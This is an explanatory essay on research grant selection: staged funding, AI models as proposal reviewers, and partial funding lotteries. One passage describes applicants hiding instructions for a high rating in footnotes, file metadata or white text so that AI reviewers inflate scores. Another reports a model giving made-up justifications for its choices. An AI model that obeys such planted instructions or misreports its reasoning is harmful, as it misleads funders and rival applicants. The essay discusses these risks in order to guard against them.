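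In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, showed that the quantity doesn't single out knowledge, because a probe that sorts questions by any yes-or-no property, such as whether they mention a fruit, can also reduce it to zero. When the team added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each question, the probe often learned to detect which word was there instead of which answers were true. The original explanation of the accuracy figures was wrong, although the figures themselves were correct.

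A lay reviewer would have struggled to think of the irrelevant words, but could have asked the applicants what else might produce the same score and what test would rule it out. If the applicants have no answer, the reviewer can ask a specialist who works on something else.

### Paying in stages

A funder can pay for an early result instead of requiring one. It makes a small first grant, agrees with the applicant on what result would justify a larger one, and has someone else decide whether to award it. NIH has small grants that researchers often use this way, according to *Writing implementation research grant proposals*.

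Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, of which 20 would succeed, and each full project costs $300,000. It first gives every applicant $30,000 for a test that 80 per cent of the good projects and 20 per cent of the others will pass. Sixteen good projects and sixteen others pass, and each receives the remaining $270,000. The funder spends $11.64 million in total, or about $730,000 for each good project. If it paid for all 100 in full, it would spend $30 million, or $1.5 million for each good project. Testing first roughly halves the cost of each success, but it loses four good projects. It also gives applicants without early results a first chance.

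Cancer researchers use the same logic. They often treat a first group of patients and stop the trial if too few tumours shrink, as *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* explains. *Multistage designs for phase II clinical trials* warns that tumour shrinkage may not be closely related to survival, which is what patients care about. An alignment project can likewise pass its first test by lowering a score for deception without making any future system safer.

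The funder also has to decide where to set the pass mark. In Kanke's experiments, AI agents chose their own marks in advance. Four of them tested the same hypothesis about one method, and AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. If applicants set their own marks, a funder who counts only passes will reward those who set the lowest ones. It is fairer for a specialist to set comparable marks for all applicants before any of them begin.

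A failed test may also teach the funder something. The AI reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that did not meet their targets. The second decision should therefore consider why a project failed, but the funder needs to write down beforehand which reasons would count as an excuse, because otherwise any failure could be excused afterwards.

Someone other than the person who chose the project should decide whether to continue it, for the same reason that UK AISI kept its sponsors off the final panel. The higher agreement about finished conference papers suggests that the new reviewers will also have an easier task than the first. They should base their decision on the new test and ignore the pilot that won the first grant, which was selected for being good.

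Staged funding works well for the engineer who wants to train a model on a flawed reward, because three months is long enough to run the experiment on a small model. It works much less well for the mathematician studying debate. Six months without a theorem could mean that the approach is hopeless or that the proof is nearly complete, and a quick theorem may only mean that the mathematician chose an easy case. The funder could ask for a written account of what the mathematician tried and why it failed, but would need another complexity theorist to judge that account.

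Funding in stages also works badly for projects that spend their first months hiring people or building tools. Some good researchers won't leave a permanent job for a three-month grant, so a funder who offers only short first stages will tend to get applicants with less to give up.

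## AI models as reviewers

Stanford Impact Labs, a university programme that funds research on social problems, receives more than 70 letters of interest a year. Academics, practitioners and staff, often outside their own expertise, score the letters against a shared rubric and choose about 15 for subject experts to read. The programme's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test of AI in this first stage.

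Several AI agents prepared background on each proposal, including a literature review and assessments from an academic's and a practitioner's point of view. Another agent then made more than a thousand comparisons between pairs of proposals and explained each choice. The funder turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

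On more than 200 applications from four earlier years, the AI rankings identified the proposals that eventually won funding about as well as the generalist reviewers did, though the two shortlists differed somewhat. The funder gives no figure for the agreement and does not name the model. The AI ranking took two days and cost about $200, while the usual process costs about $3,000.

Using past funding decisions as the standard favoured the generalists, because a letter they rejected could never win a grant. The AI system therefore did well to match them, but the test can't show whether either picked better research. The funder also doesn't mention any step to stop the agents from finding announcements of past grants while they searched the literature.

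In the 2025–26 round, decision-makers followed the usual process and saw the AI reports just before they settled the shortlist. The reports contained points that the reviewers had missed, and decision-makers drew on them when judging borderline proposals. Staff later used the reports to find suitable experts and prepare interview questions. Stanford Impact Labs decided to keep human review of every proposal and is exploring whether AI reports can help reviewers spend more time on the borderline ones.

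### Predicting which idea works

Research results are a better standard for judging AI reviewers than funding decisions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had groups of five specialists and an AI system pick the better idea in each of 45 pairs of published ideas. The system was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which they had trained on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a tool that searched for related papers. It was right for 64 per cent of the pairs, compared with 49 per cent for the groups of specialists. Using the most accurate specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the human figure only to 60 per cent.

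The gap between 29 and 22 correct answers could be due to chance, but the system was also right for 77 per cent of a full set of 1,585 pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51 per cent. A model that guessed separately each time would score only 25 per cent, because the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

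Wen and colleagues took several precautions in case the model had already seen the answers. Every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The search tool returned only earlier papers, and the descriptions of the ideas left out the results. The researchers also tested the system on unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' experiment on carrying out ideas. It was right in 21 of 33 comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time.

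OpenAI has since released much stronger models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found that GPT-5, without special training, scored 61 per cent on a different set of pairs under the same strict scoring. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, reached 77 per cent after training on past results in language research. Both scored about 46 per cent on pairs from other subjects, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules. Those pairs included ideas whose results were closer together, so part of the drop may be due to harder questions.

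Alignment was one of the five topics in the 45 pairs that the specialists judged, so these results are somewhat relevant to the engineer's proposal to train a model on a flawed reward. A funder could ask a model whether the planned method is likely to beat a named alternative. But most funders have to choose between proposals with different aims, and a forecast of test scores doesn't show which aim matters more. These experiments also don't help predict whether the mathematician can prove the theorem about debate.

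### Comparisons with expert reviewers

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes their ratings. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro with the same criteria and a single prompt. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for the study.

GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers matched one expert's about as closely as two experts' rankings matched each other. But the ordinary correlation, which takes account of the size of the differences, was 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average, compared with 0.57 between two experts. The model's overall ratings were also about six points higher than the experts' on a 100-point scale, and it tended to rate very good and very bad papers closer to the middle. The researchers could not rule out that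 the papers were in its training data.

Grant applications are usually confidential, which makes them harder to study. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) obtained 2,267 applications to two British research councils. They had to analyse them on a secure system without internet access, so they used medium-sized models that anyone can download. The best was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored two sections of each application ten times. The table gives rank correlations from both studies.

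| Experts | Model | AI with one expert | Two experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjournal evaluators | GPT-5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| British grant reviewers | Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| British panel members | Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Panel members had read the reviewers' scores before giving their own, which probably explains some of their higher agreement. The reviewers are therefore a fairer comparison for Gemma, which did only slightly worse than another reviewer. Under the standard model of test scores, the average score from three such reviewers would correlate at about 0.70 with whatever reviewers in general agree on. Adding Gemma's score would raise this to about 0.73, and adding a fourth reviewer instead would raise it to 0.75. The calculation assumes that Gemma's errors are independent of the reviewers'.

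A weak model can still eliminate many strong applications if nobody checks its rejections. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (September 2026) reported that AI had eliminated half the applications to a British cybersecurity call before a person read them. If that system agreed with experts only as well as Gemma did, it would have eliminated about 32 per cent of the applications that reviewers would have placed in the top tenth. After a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, promised to look again at every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

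The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses AI more cautiously. Two experts quickly review the applications that its models score lowest, and the foundation rejects an application at that stage only if both experts also find it weak. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, report that this has saved only a small number of reviews. However, applicants lose little when the model is wrong.

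### Written criticism

A lay funder may get more from an AI model's written criticisms than from its scores, because an expert can check the criticisms. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

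The scientists judged 60 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the researchers limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers could list as many minor points as they liked, which lowers the share of their criticisms that are significant. The scientists judged 92 per cent of the best human reviewers' criticisms to be correct, compared with 86 per cent of GPT-5.2's. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and most of those were correct.

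Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews disagreed. Human reviewers of 119 articles at one medical journal made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know who had written each review, preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria. More recently, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct, even though the human reviews came from well-paid experts and were considered unusually good by editors and authors.

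These studies measure the quality of reviews of finished papers, not whether reviewers can tell which proposals will succeed. Judging what matters may also be harder for the models than finding faults. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added an AI review to each of 22,977 papers. Participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, but reported that the AI misread some equations and tables and had difficulty judging which problems were important (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

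### Errors a lay user may miss

If 86 per cent of a model's criticisms are correct and its errors are independent, a review with five criticisms will contain at least one mistake about half the time. A specialist may spot the mistake at once, but a lay reader will find it harder because all five criticisms sound equally confident. Asking the model to explain itself may not help. One model that Mule and colleagues trained often justified its choice between ideas by calling one more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

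A second model used to check the first can also make mistakes. When GPT-5 Pro compared AI and human criticisms of one paper, it reported 90 per cent agreement between the human's discovery of a unit-conversion error and the AI's objection to the wording of a question. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, which asks Coefficient Giving to fund more of this research, gives another example. Experts placed a paper on forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, partly because information from the period being predicted had leaked into the training data of the paper's model. GPT-5 Pro placed the paper at the 87th percentile, and the AI criticisms apparently missed the leak, but the automatic comparison still counted the leak as a 75 per cent match.

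Different models also tend to make the same judgments. In Kim and colleagues' study, 21 per cent of the possible pairings of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3 per cent for two human reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall found a similar pattern in scores for 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores correlated with one another at 0.34 on average but with the experts' scores at only 0.22. If r is a model's correlation with the experts and c is its correlation with another model, the average of k such models correlates with the experts at:

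r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

With these figures, five models reach 0.32, and no number of models can exceed 0.38. A funder who sees five models agree has learned much less than one who sees five independent experts agree. Giving one model several roles may not help either. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel of five reviewers, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, all played by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The panel found no more problems than a single review did.

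Thorne and colleagues tested this by planting flaws in six real British proposals. The reviews missed nearly four in five. They fully identified only about 8 per cent of the flaws affecting the team, such as the removal of key people, and almost none that made the text harder to understand. The researchers suspected that the model filled in missing explanations instead of flagging them. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, is small, and stronger ones would probably do better, but a funder can test its chosen model directly. With the applicant's permission, a specialist can add a few serious errors to an old proposal, and anyone can then count how many the model finds.

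Polished writing could also influence a model. There is little direct evidence from grant applications, but Wen and colleagues' system slightly favoured longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the weaker ideas didn't affect its judgements, and it did better than the specialists when the more mathematical idea was the worse one. Both forecasting studies had a model summarise every idea before judging it, which removes most differences in style. A funder can do the same, though the summary may omit something important or fill a gap that the applicant left.

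Applicants can manipulate a model by putting an instruction to give a high rating in a footnote, in the file's hidden data, or in white text on a white page. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation in which invisible text raised AI review scores. Printing and scanning a proposal would remove white text and hidden data, but not a visible footnote that nobody reads.

Thelwall and colleagues warn that the priorities of companies that make commercial models can influence their models' output. This gives alignment funders a further reason for caution when a proposal aims to expose flaws in a company's products, because asking that company's model to review it is, in effect, consulting a referee with a conflict of interest. Using models from several companies would reduce this problem, but it would not reduce a bias that the companies share.

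### When good writing becomes cheap

AI also changes the applications that funders receive. Applicants to ACX Grants who wrote clearly tended to succeed, but Alexander's first grantees applied in 2021, before most people could ask a model to write for them. In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where programmers send employers short written proposals and bids.

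Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal tailored to the job was useful evidence that a programmer had made an effort, and programmers who made more effort were more likely to finish the work. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250.

After AI writing tools spread, employers gave much less weight to how well a proposal was tailored to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would complete the work. Among proposals written with the hiring site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. Tailoring had been a useful signal because a good proposal took capable programmers less effort than it took weaker programmers. That difference disappeared once a model could write a good proposal for anyone in seconds.

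Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of programmers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures come from a model, and real proposals may still carry some information. Small programming jobs also differ from research grants, which usually involve longer applications and references. But the programmers' public records, including their ratings on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in estimated ability. A new alignment researcher's thin record is also a poor guide to ability, so they may have relied on a well-written proposal to stand out.

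By making proposals easier to write, AI may also bring funders more applications. Thorne and colleagues report that competitive applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) have nearly doubled since 2017, while the share that win funding has fallen from 36 to 19 per cent. In September 2026 UKRI announced changes to its assessments, partly in response to generative AI. Salmon (2026) notes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that people have partly blamed AI for the high number of applications, but that tighter budgets have also increased competition for grants. If funders use AI to deal with the extra applications, applicants will have a reason to write for the model instead of for an expert.

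A funder can recover some of the lost information by asking for something that capable applicants still find easier than others do. For example, a referee could pick one doubtful technical step in the proposal and ask the applicant to defend it in a live conversation. This gives applicants less room to impress than the interviews Habryka distrusted, but the referee would have to judge the answer.

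## Funding lotteries in New Zealand, Britain and Austria

Because reviewers disagree so much about how to rank decent proposals, some funders have stopped asking them for a complete ranking. These funders use a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and the funder picks among those at random. RoRI has recorded more than ten funders that use or have tested the method, with 11 new cases since 2022, according to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*.

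### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to draw lots. Since 2013 it has used them for Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 over as much as two years for health research too untested for its ordinary schemes. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, describe the procedure:

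1. Applicants send in a proposal of six pages, which reviewers read without the applicants' names.
2. Three panel members each answer yes or no to whether the idea could transform its field and whether the plan is viable.
3. Proposals with at least two yeses enter the pool.
4. Staff give each proposal in the pool a random number in a spreadsheet and fund them from the smallest number upwards until the money runs out.

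Chance played a limited part because the panels rejected most applications before the draw. Between 2013 and 2019 they turned down 308 of 394, or 78 per cent. The other 86 entered the pool, and 56 of them got grants. Only three of 17 won in the first year, but in 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every proposal in the pool, so the draw did not affect the results.

When a draw decides who gets funded, the funder can compare winners and losers fairly, because they differ only by luck. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the New Zealand draws to follow 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by 39 per cent. The ratio for citations was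 1.06, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43.

In an announcement by HERC, Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept. The study group was small, partly because the draws had turned down only 30 applications in seven years. The study also tested whether winning a grant helps a researcher. It could not show whether a lottery chooses better or worse projects than a panel, because everyone in the comparison had already passed the same panel.

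Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants about the lottery. Of the 126 who replied, 63 per cent accepted it for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent didn't. Only 40 per cent would accept it for other kinds of grant. Among those who knew their results, 78 per cent of winners approved, compared with 44 per cent of applicants the panel had rejected. Winners were also much more likely to reply, and weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers approval in the 2013–2018 rounds to about 50 per cent. The 2019 applicants are a better guide because they answered before they knew who had won, and 37 of those 50 people (74 per cent) approved.

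Applicants still had to convince the panel, and 75 per cent of respondents said that the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their application, which they typically put at ten days. Some advocates had hoped that lotteries would save applicants time.

### Who applies to the British Academy

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award its Small Research Grants of up to £10,000 since 2022. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from the 60 per cent or so that pass. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100.

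| Researchers' background | Applications before | Awards before | Applications after | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 11% | 19% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

Researchers who were independent or worked outside Oxford, Cambridge and London received 87 per cent of the awards, up from 85 per cent.

The share of awards going to Asian researchers rose by six percentage points, as did their share of applications. The lottery therefore seems to have changed who won mainly by changing who applied. Ken Emond, who oversees research funding at the academy, told *Nature* that many scholars had not applied before because they expected people at leading universities to take all the grants.

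Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared applications to the scheme with applications to two of the academy's fellowship programmes, before and after the switch. They estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 more applicants a year. The number of applicants rose in every group they examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants.

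A fair draw doesn't favour any group that enters it, but it can't correct bias in deciding which proposals qualify. NERC (2025), Britain's environmental research council, analysed its own partial lottery and found lower success rates for women, disabled people and ethnic minorities, both in that scheme and in the ones it replaced. The bias looked slightly smaller under the lottery, but the difference depended heavily on the luck of the draw.

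According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the academy's chief executive reported that rejected applicants were also more accepting of the outcome. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to learn what the grants produced.

### Austria's 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) created its 1000 Ideas programme for research so speculative that ordinary reviewers would probably reject it. Between 2020 and 2025 it funded 107 of 1,135 applications, and the average grant each year was between €142,000 and €171,000.

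The Austrian procedure combines a lottery with ordinary selection. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous application, and an international jury reads the highest-scoring ones. Jury members may also pick out others they think deserve attention. The jury recommends some proposals for immediate funding and judges a second group worthy of funding. The board then uses sealed letters to draw winners from the second group, about as many as the jury chose outright. Winners never learn whether the jury or the draw selected them.

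*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which the fund commissioned, concluded that under the lottery, funding followed applicants' past citations less closely and favoured people with more novel publications. Its figures give little support for this. Outside the lottery, past citations had almost no relation to success, perhaps because the reviewers didn't see names. Within the lottery, applicants whose citation record was one standard deviation better had a 16-point lower chance of winning. A fair draw can produce such a pattern only by chance, which can easily happen when few proposals take part. Drawing lots stops reputation from influencing the last step, but it is no more likely to pick a novel project than any other in the pool.

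After statistical adjustments, citation results varied more among funded 1000 Ideas researchers (standard deviation 3.0) than among winners of the fund's ordinary grants (2.5). Average citations did not clearly rise. Vingre and colleagues took the wider spread as a sign that the programme supports riskier work. However, the standard deviation for unsuccessful 1000 Ideas applicants was also about 3.0, so the programme may just attract people whose results vary more. It also differs from the ordinary grants in its small budgets, anonymous review and open request for risky ideas, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the lottery.

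Vingre writes in *Funding high-risk research* that about a quarter of awardees had projects that missed their original aims. In the full evaluation, 21 per cent of 56 awardees reported this, but another 45 per cent had not finished. Of the 31 who could answer yes or no, 12 (39 per cent) reported a failure. Funders of risky research should expect failures, but careless selection would also produce many, so the failure rate alone does not show whether a funder chose well.

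The jury doesn't seem to have avoided risky ideas. Among applicants who answered the survey, 57 per cent of those it funded outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46 per cent of those in the lottery and 40 per cent of those rejected earlier. However, the groups were small and the applicants were rating their own ideas. The lottery was acceptable to 81 per cent of awardees and 57 per cent of unsuccessful applicants. In its reply to the evaluation, FWF said that it would keep the programme and the option of drawing lots, if its budget for 2027 to 2029 allowed.

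### What random choice costs

None of the three programmes has shown whether drawing lots gives up much quality, but a simple model can estimate the loss. Suppose that scores and quality both follow bell curves and a funder can support a fifth of its applicants. The top fifth by score have scores averaging 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. How much better their research is depends on validity, the correlation between score and quality:

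gain in average quality = 1.4 × validity

The table assumes that review scores have a validity of 0.3 and that there is enough money for a fifth of the proposals. Funding the top-scoring fifth then gains 0.42 standard deviations over choosing at random from all the applicants, so the average funded project is better than about two-thirds of the pool. The gain from a partial lottery falls between the two and depends on how many proposals enter the draw.

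| Method | Gain in average quality | Chance of funding a proposal in the best 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20% by score | 0.42 | 45% |
| Fund the top 15%, then draw half of the next 10% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Draw half of the top 40% | 0.29 | 34% |
| Draw a third of the top 60% | 0.19 | 28% |
| Draw from everyone | 0 | 20% |

The last column matters most if a few projects hold most of the value. Suppose that two of 100 proposals are worth far more than all the rest together. Funding by score would then yield more than twice as much value on average as a full lottery, even though the scores are poor. It would miss both valuable projects about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the full lottery. A funder looking for rare successes therefore loses more by choosing at random than a funder whose projects are all worth roughly the same.

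Reviewers may be worse at recognising exceptional proposals than merely good ones, contrary to what the comparison assumes. The evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment gave lower scores to highly novel work. If only one exceptional proposal in ten scored in the top fifth, funding a fifth of all proposals by lottery would support about twice as many exceptional ones as funding the top fifth by score. A partial lottery would help only the proposals that passed the reviewers' threshold, so reviewers would have to set it low enough to include strange ideas.

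### Objections to drawing lots

A lottery still requires expertise, because someone has to decide which proposals enter the draw. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals are sound, and that each of three specialists approves 70 per cent of the sound ones and 30 per cent of the others. If a proposal needs two approvals, about 16 sound ones and 17 others will pass, so a draw will pick a sound one nearly half the time. If three lay readers guess instead, only a fifth of the pool will be sound, the same as with no screening. A lay funder therefore still needs experts to screen proposals, but the lottery spares them the harder job of ranking the strongest ones.

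A lottery may also fund a harmful project. If one of 30 proposals in the pool is dangerous and the funder draws ten, it has a one in three chance of funding the dangerous one. An ordinary panel could make the same mistake, but its members have another chance to notice the danger when they compare the finalists. A funder can restore that chance by having someone check every proposal for harm before the draw. The Austrian board can overturn the jury's choices at this point, although it has never done so. In alignment, the person checking would need to know, for example, whether publishing a way to train deceptive models would help researchers more than it would help people who wanted to misuse it.

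A lottery may also attract more applicants, as it did in Britain. If the number of awards stays the same, a rise from 600 to 1,100 applications cuts each applicant's chance by 45 per cent and gives reviewers 83 per cent more to read. Some of the new applicants may be excellent people who would not otherwise have applied, but the New Zealand survey suggests that a lottery saves applicants little time in preparing their applications.

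A higher-education foundation in Hamburg, Germany, avoids the extra reading by drawing lots to decide who may submit a full application, according to Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on *Nature*'s reporting. Women's share of the grants rose from 38 to about 47 per cent, and the estimated cost of review fell by 68 per cent.

In the model, the order of the steps does not affect average quality. Picking half the applicants at random and then funding the best 40 per cent of them gives the same gain of 0.29 as funding a random half of the top 40 per cent, but reviewers read only half as many proposals. However, the funder may reject the best proposal unread. That is hard to defend to the applicant, though a funder with very few specialists may already be rejecting people without reading their proposals properly.

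Drawing lots among all proposals above the threshold can also let a weak proposal beat a clearly stronger one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this objection to the most common design, which the British Academy and the New Zealand council both use. Several New Zealand applicants suggested funding the outstanding proposals first and drawing lots only for the rest, which is roughly what Austria does.

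Even then, a small change in one proposal's score can alter other applicants' chances. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), a funder has one award left and two proposals in the draw, each with a 50 per cent chance. If a slightly higher score brings a third proposal into the draw, the first two proposals' chances fall to 33 per cent each. The paper recommends lotteries without such sudden jumps.

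Some philosophers of science object that a project's value depends on how it fits with existing methods and open questions, and that choosing at random leaves out experts' judgment of that fit. This is a good argument against a lottery without reviewers, but a panel can consider fit when it sets the threshold for entering the draw. Public funders also have to explain to taxpayers why they award public money by chance. This is less of a problem for private alignment funders, though their donors may also ask for an explanation.

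### Breaking ties

The Swiss National Science Foundation, which awards about $1 billion a year, uses lotteries more sparingly. Its reviewers can identify the best and worst applications, but many of the others get nearly identical grades, and the funding line falls among them. For a while, reviewers added pluses and minuses to the grades to separate these applications, but doing so may have created distinctions where there were none.

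Since 2022 the foundation has used a statistical model that gives each application a range of plausible ranks instead of a single position. Applications whose range lies wholly above the funding line are funded, and those whose range lies wholly below it are rejected. Applications whose range crosses the line fall into a grey zone, where the panel may either draw lots among them or reject them all, according to Huxiu.

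A small funder can do something similar without the model. When k reviewers score a proposal independently, the uncertainty in their average is roughly:

standard error = s / √k

Here s is the standard deviation of their scores. For the ARM Fund application with scores of 4, 3 and 1, the average of 2.67 has a standard error of 0.88, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which side of the fund's threshold the application belongs on. Three scores also give only a crude estimate of the uncertainty, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula suggests because these managers have read the same assessment.

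In the model, breaking ties by lot, as in the second row of the table, does only about 0.01 standard deviations worse than strict ranking. The benefits are also modest. Reviewers spend less time arguing over tiny differences, and unconscious preferences have less influence on borderline cases. A lay funder could accept the specialists' clear favourites, reject the proposals they clearly dislike, and draw lots for the few that remain.

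### A lottery for alignment grants

No alignment funder appears to have tried a lottery. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy for grants but had too few people to evaluate applications. According to its *Grant Program*, it therefore considered only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, though it planned to open public calls. Nominations save the funder even more work than a lottery, but they exclude researchers whom no such expert knows.

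An alignment funder that tried a lottery would struggle to find out whether it worked. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) estimated how large and long a proper trial would need to be, using a British health research programme as their example. The funder would randomly assign fundable proposals to either a lottery or the usual committee, and later compare the results of the projects funded by each route. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, it would need 264 funded projects, or 1,320 applications if one in five succeeds. A large funder that could enter 180 applications a year would take 7.3 years to make the awards, and would not know how patients had fared until about year 17.

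The real difference is probably smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. In the model, funding by rank beats a lottery that funds half of the top 40 per cent by 0.13 standard deviations. Detecting a gap that small with the same probability would take about 2,500 funded projects, more than 40 times as many as the Alignment Project's first round supported. The trial would need to be larger still if a few projects produced most of the value, because one lucky award could decide the comparison. It would also need a measure of how much each project reduced the risk from AI, which nobody has.

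A funder can answer some questions without running a real lottery. Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow experiments", in which the funder makes its awards as usual and simulates which proposals a lottery would have picked. An alignment funder could see within a day how many more newcomers would have won, or how often the draw would have rejected the specialists' favourites. The simulation can't show what the unfunded projects would have achieved.

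Breaking ties with a random draw would help with that, because the borderline winners and losers would form a fair comparison like the one in New Zealand. With ten tied proposals a year and money for five, a single funder would need about 26 years to detect a 0.4 standard deviation effect of winning a grant. Ten such funders that kept the same records and pooled them could do it in under three years, plus the time the projects take to produce results.
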